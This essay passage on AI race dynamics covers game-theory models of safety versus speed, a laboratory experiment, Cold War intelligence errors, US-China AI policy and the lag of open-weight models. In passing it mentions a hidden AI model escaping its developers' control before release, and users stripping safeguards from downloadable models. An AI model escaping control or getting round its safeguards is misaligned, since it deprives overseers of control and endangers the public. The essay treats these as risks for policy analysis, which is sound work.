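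If everyone's capability is public, what matters is the gap Δ between the best team and the runner-up. The runner-up can overtake by taking Δ fewer precautions than the leader. If the leader's safety is s, the runner-up would then win with an AI that works with probability s − Δ. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. Overtaking does not pay as long as

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or s ≤ Δ/e

The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, the highest level at which nobody wants to overtake it. If the two are close, that level is very low. The formulas give these risks for two teams:

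| Setting | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1.5, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| μ = 3, e = 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the first row, teams that know neither team's capability both choose a safety level of 0.75. When each team knows only its own capability, the stronger team has an average capability of 1 and so an average safety level of 0.5. When both teams know both capabilities, the average gap between those capabilities is 0.5, which gives an average safety level just under 0.5 because safety cannot exceed 1, however large the gap.

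Nearly all the added danger in that row comes from the teams learning their own strength, which no secrecy rule could prevent. A policy can only affect what the teams know about one another. That knowledge doubles the risk when μ = 3 and enmity is at its maximum, but lowers it when μ = 1 and e = 0.5. The last row also qualifies the earlier finding about enmity, because halving enmity removes the risk only while the teams don't know their own strength.

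Extra competitors increase the risk if capabilities are all unknown or all public, but they can reduce it if each team knows only its own capability. In that case, the weak teams take the risks, and the winner among many teams is unlikely to be weak. At e = 0.5 and μ = 6, the risk is already small with two teams, at about 2%, and falls to 0.5% with five. Armstrong and colleagues think splitting up teams would be useful only in very specific situations.

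### When luck decides

In this model the highest score always wins, which leaves no room for a weaker laboratory to stumble on the right idea. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, put luck back in. Their competitors are two states developing a dangerous military technology. Each state's performance, k, is again its capability minus its safety, but state 1 now wins with probability

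exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)]

The number m is the race's decisiveness. With m = 1, a state that leads by 0.2 wins 55% of the time, and with m = 10 it wins 88% of the time. As m grows without limit, the better performer's chance of winning approaches 100%, and the model becomes the two-team version of Armstrong and colleagues' model.

A more decisive race is generally more dangerous, because giving up a little safety raises a state's chance of winning by more. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove this for cases where states know nobody's capabilities or only their own, except where the risk is already zero. When all capabilities are public, they prove only that a perfectly decisive race is riskier than one decided by pure luck, but in their simulations the risk rises sharply over most of the range between the two.

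Luck also affects whether a race is safer when capabilities are public. In the main example, with μ = 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public capabilities are more dangerous than private ones when m is above about 6, and safer when luck matters more and m is below that. At m = 6, a state that is level with its rival and gives up a tenth of full safety raises its chance of winning from 50% to 65%. When capabilities are public, most of the danger comes from close races. As luck plays a larger part in deciding those races, each side gains less by reducing safety, and both quickly become more careful. When capabilities are private, the danger comes mainly from states that know they are weak, and luck changes their behaviour less.

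*Racing to the Precipice* presented knowledge mostly as a hazard. Emery-Xu and colleagues substantially correct this view, concluding that openness is safer early in a race, when nobody knows which approach will work, and secrecy is safer near the end. They illustrate the change with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 it would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942, the uncertainty had shrunk enough that the United States could forecast how long the work would take.

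This advice would be hard to follow. A government would have to judge how decisive the race is, which the model assumes both sides already know. It would also have to stop sharing information just when its rival had the most reason to worry about what it was hiding.

The historical evidence is thin. Emery-Xu and colleagues contrast two cases. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States responded with its own satellite four months later. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race. These cases fit the theory, but they differ in many ways besides secrecy. The Sputnik case also shows only that the United States hurried, which does not necessarily mean it took fewer precautions.

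The effect of a large gap between rivals depends on how hostile they are. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a moderately hostile laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues, discussing an earlier version of that work, write that a larger gap increases the risk when enmity is high. This resembles the "Subversion" world described earlier, in which the laggard gambles because it has no better way to win.

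Emery-Xu and colleagues also model a race in which the loser's work adds to the danger, as it would if both states ran hazardous tests before either finished. The winner's share of overall safety is γ, and the loser's is 1 − γ. If neither state knows its capability and enmity is at its maximum, the precautions each takes are proportional to γ. When both states count equally, γ is 0.5, and each takes half the precautions it would take if only the winner's safety mattered. Safety becomes a public good because each state bears the full burden of its own caution but receives only part of the benefit, so a second racer whose own tests are dangerous can make the first less careful.

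### Firms that choose their speed

In the models described so far, each competitor decides on safety once and cannot revise that decision after seeing what the others do. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time. Fudenberg and Koh published the working paper in September 2026, the same month that the heads of several AI companies called for slower development.

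Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1, and its capability is the sum of its past progress. The safety threshold, which is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed rate g, also between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen only while at least one firm is above the threshold, and it permanently ends both firms' profits. The hazard, λ, is the rate at which disasters arrive during that time. Racing means going at full speed, and pacing means advancing at speed g, level with the threshold.

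A firm's own progress makes its profit grow at rate α, and its rival's progress reduces that growth at rate β, which is smaller than α. When both race, profits therefore grow at α − β. When both pace, they grow at g(α − β). Let r be the rate at which firms discount future profits. If both firms start at the threshold, and the hazard is the same at any distance above it, the values of the two paths per unit of current profit are:

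Both pace: 1 / [r − g(α − β)]

Both race: 1 / [r − (α − β) + λ]

The first is larger when

λ > (1 − g)(α − β)

It is better that both firms slow down than race if the danger this avoids is greater than the profit growth each firm loses.

There is a second, higher cutoff for a firm that is slightly ahead of a rival that will race whatever happens. If the leader slows down, it gives up (1 − g)α of its own growth, and it gets nothing back, because the rival's progress goes on hurting it as before. Slowing down for a while still pays if λ is greater than (1 − g)α. The two cutoffs divide the possible hazards into three regions:

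| Hazard | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, and no permanent pacing |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not racing |

These results apply to firms that respond to current capabilities, not to the whole history of the race. If the hazard grows with distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable.

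Suppose, for illustration, that α is 20% a year, β is 10%, r is 15%, and g is 0.5, meaning safety advances half as fast as capability can. The cutoffs are then hazards of 5% and 10% a year. At a hazard of 7%, joint pacing is worth 10 times a year's current profit and joint racing is worth 8.3 times. If faster safety research raised g to 0.9, the cutoffs would fall to 1% and 2%, because pacing would hardly slow the firms down.

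The middle region works like an assurance game, and the lowest like a deadlock. At a 4% hazard, the chance of disaster within ten years is about one in three, yet the firms in this example would still race because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted the harm to everyone else.

Even firms that want to pace may have waited too long. If they are already above the threshold, they have to stop until safety catches up, and what they have already built could still cause a disaster during the pause. At a 7% hazard, with the numbers above, two tied firms would accept a pause of up to about 20 months. If safety took longer than that to catch up, both would do better by racing on. An agreement therefore has the best chance early, as in Abraham and colleagues' model.

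Fudenberg and Koh model profit-maximizing firms, and only suggest that their results might apply to competition between the United States and China. Going from firms to states is a large step, because a state may care less about income than about being dominated. In the model, a lead also raises profits without ending the contest, so the model does not cover a race in which the winner can permanently disarm or shut out the loser. In practice, no one would know exactly where the safety threshold lies, either.

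### Progress that rivals cannot see

In the model so far, each firm sees the other's progress at once. If one speeds up, the other can follow immediately, and neither can gain much of a lead. AI companies, however, use new systems internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag, L, between developing a capability and deploying it, and rivals see the capability only when it is deployed.

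A firm that breaks a promise to pace can now race in secret for a lag L before its rival notices, building a lead of (1 − g)L. The rival may then start racing too, but the firm keeps its lead and earns extra profit from it until disaster strikes. When the hazard is between the two cutoffs, joint pacing can therefore survive only up to some maximum lag. With the same invented numbers, that maximum is about 4.7 years at a 7% hazard and one year at 5.5%. Pacing fails at any lag if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and can survive any lag if it is above the upper one. With hidden progress, however, joint racing is always an equilibrium too.

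Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to an outside evaluator. They probably understate the case for doing so, because they assume that a hidden AI model is harmless until its release. A model that escapes its developers' control could do damage before then.

Information can make a race more or less dangerous, depending on what it reveals and whether rivals can respond. In *Racing to the Precipice*, where it increases the danger, teams learn how strong they and their rivals are, then make a single choice that nobody can respond to. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm learns whether its rival is still holding back and can respond. A government deciding what to disclose would want to show that it is keeping its promise to hold back without showing how close the contest is. That may be hard, since evidence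 about a model's progress is usually also evidence about its capability.

Delays in learning about a rival's restraint can also do harm. An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), studies firms that cannot restart once they stop. Each learns that the other has stopped only after a random delay. If firms learn this slowly enough, it can be an equilibrium for both to race forever, and disaster is then certain. A firm that stopped first would fall behind while its rival, unaware that it had stopped, kept adding to the danger.

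They then suppose that the rival may be a type that never stops. When two rational firms would both prefer to stop at once, but have little trust in each other's rationality, they race to ruin in every equilibrium. If they have a great deal of trust, an endless race between them is very unlikely. With a moderate amount, either outcome is possible, and faster detection can backfire. Each firm then loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself, and this temptation to go second can eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop immediately. That equilibrium returns only when detection becomes faster still.

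### An experiment with people

All these results assume competitors who calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as competing companies in a simplified race. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each extra round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two shared them if they tied.

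In every round, Unsafe also earned more than Safe, with 2.4 points rather than 1 against a Safe rival and 2 rather than 0.6 against an Unsafe one. Each round was therefore a deadlock in the game-theory sense, since both players earned more when both chose Unsafe than when both chose Safe. The reason to choose Safe was the risk of a setback at the end, which could wipe out everything a winner or tied player had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

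Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions in advance. They expected people to choose more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and people's general attitude to risk to predict how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. The rules of the race may help explain why the higher maximum made no visible difference. Against a rival who always played Safe, a player could win the whole prize by choosing Unsafe just once in nine rounds, which carried only a 10% risk of a setback even in the 90% group.

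The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results. Its participants' average choices differed significantly from those in both other groups. The signs of the test results and regressions suggest more Unsafe choices at 10%, as one would expect, although a caption in the paper gives the opposite direction.

Fernández Domingos and Han found the results behind the paper's title through exploratory analysis, after their predictions had failed. The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest pattern is that people followed their rivals. For someone who had just chosen Safe, and whose position in the race was average, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Even this pattern is not firmly established, because in the regression they had planned beforehand, which allows for differences between pairs,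 the coefficient is less than half as large and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

The evidence that people choose Unsafe more often when they are behind is weaker. Participants who were behind did so after a round in which both had played Safe, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest regressions (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113). In the simpler regressions, people who were ahead were if anything slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that none of these associations shows that one round's choice caused the next.

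The experiment is weak evidence about catastrophe, because the risk was private. A careless winner could lose its own earnings, but its carelessness could harm a rival only by making the rival more likely to lose the race. If the risk were shared, people might become more reckless, because others would bear part of the loss, or more careful, because a disaster would leave no winner. To find out, an experimenter would have to let one player's unsafe choices destroy both players' earnings, and vary how much they stood to lose.

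## Mistaken beliefs about what rivals are doing

Unlike the players in that experiment, who could see each other's moves, governments often have to guess what their rivals are doing. At least twice in the twentieth century, the United States hurried to keep up with a weapons programme that was far smaller than it feared.

### The German bomb

Otto Hahn's laboratory in Berlin did much of the work that led to the discovery of nuclear fission, and in April 1939 Germany began a uranium project. Physicists who had fled the Nazis admired the colleagues they had left behind, especially Werner Heisenberg, and feared that they would build an atomic bomb. This fear was one of the main reasons for the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme to build the bomb first. In 1943, the same fear led Norwegian saboteurs and Allied bombers to attack the works in occupied Norway that supplied Germany with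 heavy water for reactor experiments. Before the Normandy landings in June 1944, the Allies also prepared special equipment in case German troops put radioactive poison on the beaches, but it was not needed.

In late 1943 General Leslie Groves, the director of the Manhattan Project, set up the Alsos Mission to find out how close Germany was to building an atomic bomb. Its soldiers and scientists followed the Allied armies through Italy, France and Germany, seizing papers and questioning physicists. By December 1944 they had concluded that the German project was still at the experimental stage and posed no threat of a bomb.

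Work on the American bomb continued, and the first test took place two months after Germany surrendered. By then the project had other purposes. The United States was still at war with Japan, and Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in September 1944 that they might use the bomb there. The Manhattan Project's intelligence staff, though, thought Japan had made little progress towards a bomb. The Soviet Union was also becoming a concern, and part of the Alsos Mission's job was to keep German research out of Soviet hands. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 because there was no German bomb to deter, but his colleagues stayed.

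The fear of coming second therefore explains the start of the project much better than its completion. The fear was reasonable in 1942, when even a small chance of a Nazi bomb could justify a large effort. It did not lead Germany to speed up its own work, because Groves kept the project secret, partly to prevent that.

### The missile gap

The other mistake was about intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out long-range missiles "like sausages". American forecasts rose quickly:

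| Date | Who made the estimate | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | US intelligence agencies | Up to 10 prototypes by mid-1959 |
| August 1958 | US intelligence agencies | 100 in 1960, perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| 1959 | Joseph Alsop, a newspaper columnist | 1,500 by 1963 |
| January 1960 | US Air Force representatives | More than 800 by 1963 |
| September 1961 | US intelligence agencies, with satellite photographs | No more than 25 |

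The Soviet Union actually had between four and ten intercontinental missiles, depending on the count, while the United States had 57. The Soviet missile of the time took up to 20 hours to prepare for launch, which made it an easy target, and the Soviets chose to wait for a better one.

John F. Kennedy made the supposed missile gap with the Soviet Union a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. Weeks after he took office, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no gap, or that if there was one it favoured the United States. President Johnson said in 1967 that satellite photographs had shown American guesses about Soviet missile numbers to be far off, and that the United States had been building things it didn't need.

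### How a false alarm lasts

Secrecy on both sides kept Americans believing in the missile gap. Khrushchev's bluff worked because Americans could not inspect his factories. President Eisenhower had photographs from U-2 spy planes, which had been flying over the Soviet Union since 1956, and they showed no large missile force. But he would not publish them because the flights broke international law. The Soviets had protested on the day of the first flight, so his secrecy mainly kept the truth from American voters.

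Worst-case planning also made the error hard to correct. When the U-2 photographs showed no missiles, General Curtis LeMay argued that the missiles were in places the planes had not photographed. A search that finds nothing should reassure a government more if it was likely to find a real programme. Suppose a government is 70% sure that its rival is racing, and its spies find nothing. If the spies would miss a real programme 80% of the time, the government should still be 65% sure. If it used satellites that would miss one only 5% of the time, and they found nothing, it should be about 10% sure.

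Whether a government relies on the spies' report or the satellites can decide whether it races. In the worked example with a catastrophe cost of 3, a government needed to be at least 43% sure that its rival would hold back before it would hold back too. It is only 35% sure after the spies' report, so it races, but the satellites make it 90% sure, so it holds back.

Analysts can also extrapolate badly from a real observation. In 1956 a U-2 photographed the bombers at one Soviet airbase, and the Americans estimated the size of the whole fleet by assuming that other bases held similar numbers. In fact the entire fleet was at that base. The US Air Force responded to the supposed bomber gap by expanding its own fleet, which peaked at more than 2,500 bombers.

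The alarm helped the Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers and produced some of the highest estimates. It also gave Kennedy a campaign issue, which he kept using after officials briefed him in July 1960. He may not have believed them, since McNamara later said that a senator had leaked the inflated Air Force figures to Kennedy.

A government still cannot safely assume that its rivals are doing less than it fears. A 1979 review found that American intelligence had underestimated how fast Soviet missiles were becoming more accurate, and the Soviet Union hid a large biological weapons programme for years after it signed the treaty banning such weapons.

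### What the two governments say they want from AI

In AI, the fear is that a rival is already racing to superintelligence. The published plans of the United States and China do not put the same weight on that goal:

| Aim | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| General intelligence | A commission that advises Congress proposed a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI in 2024. | The AI+ Initiative does not mention AGI. The five-year plan of March 2026 has one cautious line about exploring paths to it. |
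| Industry and science | The AI Action Plan of July 2025 promotes data centres and exports of American AI. The Genesis Mission of November 2025 brings frontier models into government science. | AI+ is mainly about spreading AI through the economy. A policy of January 2026 covers manufacturing. |
| Military use | The action plan speeds up military purchases of AI. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. | Xi Jinping wants "intelligentized" armed forces, largely modernized by 2035 and world-class by mid-century. |

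The American position is less clear than the action plan's title, *Winning the Race*, suggests. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, calling the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology rather than Chinese. A country can win that contest for market share without building a superintelligence.

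China's leaders have mostly talked about applying AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Politburo study session in April 2025 at which Xi called for AI development to be strongly oriented towards applications. In a collection from Tsinghua University, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Lu Chuanying of Tongji University says he thinks the United States concentrates its resources on ever better models, while China treats general AI as infrastructure to spread through the economy. Lu also writes that Chinese strategy documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. The line in the 2026 five-year plan seems to contradict him, but the difference may lie in translation, since Transformer points out that the Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI".

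### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Published plans are weak evidence on their own, because a government with a secret programme would leave it out of them. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that people in Washington wonder whether China's focus on applications is a "fake out" for a project hidden in the mountains. He said they wonder this because they find it so obvious that AGI will transform the world. Their suspicion resembles LeMay's argument about the missing missiles and Harari's imaginary laboratory under the Bavarian Alps.

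Money and computing power are harder to hide than intentions. Sheehan put OpenAI's value at nearly $800 billion, against about $20 billion for leading Chinese AI companies that have gone public. The Chinese figure must exclude giants such as Alibaba, which can fund AI research from their other businesses, but the difference is still large. Transformer reports that Zhipu AI, one of the best-known Chinese developers, had raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. It also finds no concerted effort by Beijing to centralize the country's computing power, which a state-led AGI project would probably require.

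Most of the specialists quoted in these reports therefore doubt that Beijing is racing to AGI. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese see several races, and care most about the race to use AI in factories, humanoid robots and internet-connected devices. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said China's leaders were less "AGI-pilled" than the Americans, meaning less convinced that AGI is coming and will change everything. Rendall and colleagues find that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", and they see much less secrecy than surrounded the early nuclear programmes.

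These assessments are not all independent. Rendall and colleagues rely partly on Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who also worked on the paper behind Transformer's article. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubted that an AGI race was under way, but they also co-wrote the paper by Rendall and colleagues. The judgements of Sheehan, Kennedy and Sullivan provide more independent evidence.

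Other evidence suggests that China is racing to build advanced AI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said that they want to build AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the state-owned Bank of China's announcement of one trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion) in investment, and a Reuters report that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. In April 2026 the White House accused Chinese actors of copying American frontier models on an industrial scale by training on their output, though it did not say that Beijing had approved this. The Washington Examiner opinion article *AI is America's strategic asset China plans to dominate* (2025) claims that the Communist Party sees AI dominance as a race for geopolitical control.

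Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, questions the idea that China has chosen to hold back. He told the Los Angeles Times that the heads of top Chinese laboratories complain about their shortage of computing power, and that some say they may never catch up with the Americans. On this view, a lack of chips keeps China from racing, and it might start if it had them.

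The spending figures are therefore good evidence that China has no project on the American scale today, but poor evidence about whether it would start one if it had the means. An American government needs to know that before it agrees to hold back. If Beijing simply cares more about factories than about AGI, a larger supply of advanced chips would mostly go into applications, whereas if Remler is right, much of it would go into frontier models.

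The most visible race to AGI is among companies, most of them American. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh making this point, which fits what developers told Harari about their competitors.

### Does talk of a race start one?

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, treated talk of an AI race and an actual race as separate dangers. They warned that racing could make conflict more likely and lead developers to neglect safety, and they looked for ways to describe AI that would encourage cooperation instead. But they wrote that talk of a race reflected real changes, including companies' competition for a small pool of researchers and China's announcement that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

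Ó hÉigeartaigh has since gone further, and now calls the story of an American–Chinese race for global dominance a fiction promoted mostly by Western actors, many of whom profit from it. Transformer gives examples. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restrictions on facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models would let China take the lead.

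Rendall and colleagues compare this lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. The missile gap is one example. But a warning can be true even when the people giving it stand to gain, so their motives are a reason to check their claims rather than reject them.

Talk can cause a race only if the two countries are in something like an assurance game. In such a game, a speech that destroys each side's confidence in the other's restraint can push both into racing, even if the speech was false when given. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same speech would make no difference. How much reason people have to worry about rhetoric therefore depends on which game they believe the countries are in.

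There is some evidence that talk of a race has effects in China. Samm Sacks, a researcher at New America, attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, just as the American action plan came out. A Chinese participant said the plan's first line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which American controls on technology provoke a Chinese response and then harsher controls. In June 2026, the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* announced a Cambridge collection of essays that challenges the arms-race framing. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports the contributors' warning that the framing could become self-fulfilling.

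This is evidence of mistrust and of policies that reinforce one another. It does not yet show that Beijing has moved money or chips into a superintelligence project because of what Americans said. If Beijing later commits resources to one, the cause will be hard to identify. Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that can break into computer systems, alarmed both governments in 2026, and Remler said it impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". Seeing such a model could lead a government to start racing even if it had heard no talk of a race.

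The main reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh is that the rivalry is real whatever anyone calls it. One of the better versions comes from China, where Qi Haotian writes in the Tsinghua collection that Beijing has repeatedly said it does not want an AI arms race. But neither side, he says, is willing to look weak in military AI, and each answers the other's deployments with more of its own. He fears that they could "win the race but lose security". He also thinks the problem goes beyond the security dilemma, because each country hopes to gain from the new technology as well as protect what it has.

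Qi's account could be true even if China is not racing to superintelligence. Two countries can compete hard over drones, command systems and factory robots while only one of them has companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars to develop AGI. It would therefore be a mistake to treat evidence of military competition as evidence of a superintelligence race. The two may not stay separate, however, because they use the same chips and many of the same methods.

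### How each side reads an offer to hold back

A government that expects its rival to race will suspect a trick in any offer of restraint. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese naturally see American proposals to limit a capability as "a trap". People who attended talks in Geneva in 2024 said the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to export controls, which Beijing regards as an attempt to hold China back.

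Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favours cooperation on high-risk uses of AI, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a May 2026 newsletter article. But she says China will not let the United States alone define the rules for assessing risks and reviewing technology. She also warns against using security as a reason to restrict open-source models or scientific exchange.

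Some Americans are just as suspicious of Chinese offers. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that China knows it is behind in frontier models and chips, and benefits if everyone else slows down while it tries to catch up. The institute compares this with Soviet behaviour in nuclear arms control. When Chinese officials say China is behind, some Americans take this as a negotiating tactic, because they believe China won overly generous terms by making similar claims when it joined the World Trade Organization.

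Both suspicions have some basis, because a limit on AI can favour either side depending on its details. A ban on training any model larger than today's largest would stop the leading American companies and give Chinese companies time to catch up. A limit on each country's stock of advanced chips, set at present levels, would keep China behind. So each government has reason to ask what the other would give up under its own proposal. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. Neither side gave up much by agreeing to this, which may be why the agreement was possible.

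## What one country's rules can and cannot reach

If governments suspect a trick in each other's offers, what a country can achieve alone matters a lot. Harari says no nation can regulate AI or bioengineering by itself. Whether he is right depends on the problem, because some problems need every country's help and others need only one country to act.

A global public good benefits people everywhere, including those who did nothing to provide it. *Why Cooperate?* (2007), by the economist Scott Barrett, sorts these goods by whose efforts supply them. In an aggregate-effort problem, such as climate change, the result depends on the total of all countries' efforts. In a weakest-link problem, it depends on the country that does least, as when polio spreads again from the last country that still has it. A single best effort, such as deflecting an asteroid, needs only one capable country or a small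 group. Mutual restraint requires countries to agree on what none of them will do.

Harari's dangers fall into different categories:

| Danger | Type of problem | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Mutual restraint | Every nuclear-armed state has to refrain from attacking. |
| Ecological collapse | Aggregate effort | The damage from all countries adds up. |
| Loss of control of AI, or escape of an engineered germ | Weakest link | One careless developer or laboratory could harm everyone. |
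| Killer robots and engineered babies | Mutual restraint | Each country fears that others will gain an advantage. |

Few of these problems require every country to cooperate. A review of *Why Cooperate?* points out that the world can limit climate change without help from Monaco or Montenegro. Similarly, the weakest link in frontier AI is the least careful developer that can build a frontier model, and most countries have no developer that can build one. Restraint also does not always have to be mutual. President Nixon renounced American biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same.

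One country could provide some defences against these dangers for everyone, for example by developing a vaccine against an engineered germ and sharing it. According to the review, a state often gains enough from such a project to pay for it alone, though its leaders would still rather someone else paid. It would be harder to protect everyone with a reliable method of controlling advanced AI, because careless developers would also have to use it.

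### Twenty laboratories

Suppose, as an illustration, that 20 laboratories around the world do the same dangerous work. Each has a 1% chance of a serious accident every year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one accident in a year is

1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18.2%

A country with five of these laboratories makes them completely safe. That leaves 15 dangerous ones, and the yearly chance falls to 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or 14.0%. But the laboratories may respond to the rules by leaving:

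| What happens | Yearly chance of an accident |
|---|---|
| No country makes rules | 18.2% |
| The five laboratories stay and become safe | 14.0% |
| Two of the five move abroad and keep their 1% risk | 15.7% |
| All five move abroad and keep their 1% risk | 18.2% |
| All five move abroad and their risk doubles to 2% | 22.3% |

National rules can help without being enough. Even if nobody leaves the country, the chance of at least one accident in ten years only falls from 87% to 78%. If the risk doubles in the new location, three departures are enough to make the world less safe than it was with no rules.

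This example treats all the laboratories as equally dangerous. Suppose instead that 19 have a yearly risk of 0.1% each and one has a risk of 15%, for a combined risk of 16.6%. A country that eliminates the risk at five of the careful laboratories lowers the combined risk only to 16.2%. If the careless laboratory is one of its five, the combined risk falls to 1.5%. In a weakest-link problem, which country regulates matters much more than how many laboratories it has.

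### Moving the work or ordering it from abroad

Computing power is a recent case of relocation in AI. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), demand for the chips then fell in China and rose in nearby countries, where new data centres rented computing time to Chinese companies. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly appeared among the top ten importers of AI chips.

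In October 2023 the American government barred sales of AI chips to third countries when the chips were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. The rule did not expressly mention renting, so a company that could not lawfully buy the chips could apparently still use them over the internet. Data centres serving customers in China moved abroad.

These companies were avoiding a limit on their access to chips and did not have to move their own staff, so the case is weaker evidence that a frontier developer would leave a country over safety rules. Such a developer would have to find enough chips and electricity in the new country and persuade its researchers to move there. Governments can also make moving harder, as China reportedly did when it told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. But researchers do move when they have strong enough reasons, as did the physicists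 who fled the Nazis and took their knowledge of fission with them. A small biology laboratory would be easier to move than a frontier AI company.

Customers can also switch to a foreign supplier without anyone moving. OpenRouter is a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of AI models. Seven of its ten most-used models in August 2026 were Chinese, according to a study by Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The best freely downloadable model cost 60% as much as the leading American model and scored only slightly lower. Heavy use may not have brought large sales, though, since companies that keep their models private took 96% of the revenue from models on OpenRouter between May and September 2025.

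When the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, the model took first place on a widely watched coding leaderboard. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that David Sacks took this as a sign that the United States could not risk slowing AI down with excessive regulation. His argument works well for rules that only make American products more expensive. It is weaker for rules against a dangerous ability that only the best American models have, because customers cannot get that ability from a foreign model until one catches up.

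### Models that anyone can download

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Some companies publish their weights, while others keep them private and sell access over the internet. No government can recall published weights from everyone who has copied them. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* explains that users can also easily get round a published model's built-in safeguards because nobody controls access.

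The lag between closed and open-weight models therefore partly determines how long restrictions on closed models can work. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open model's score and looks for the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched it. Epoch AI (2026), a research organization, makes a similar comparison with an index that combines many tests. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses Epoch's separate index for hacking and other cyber skills. Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), run their own tests. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports CAISI's result.

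| Source | Abilities tested | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average of the best models since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, in The Decoder | General and cyber | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |

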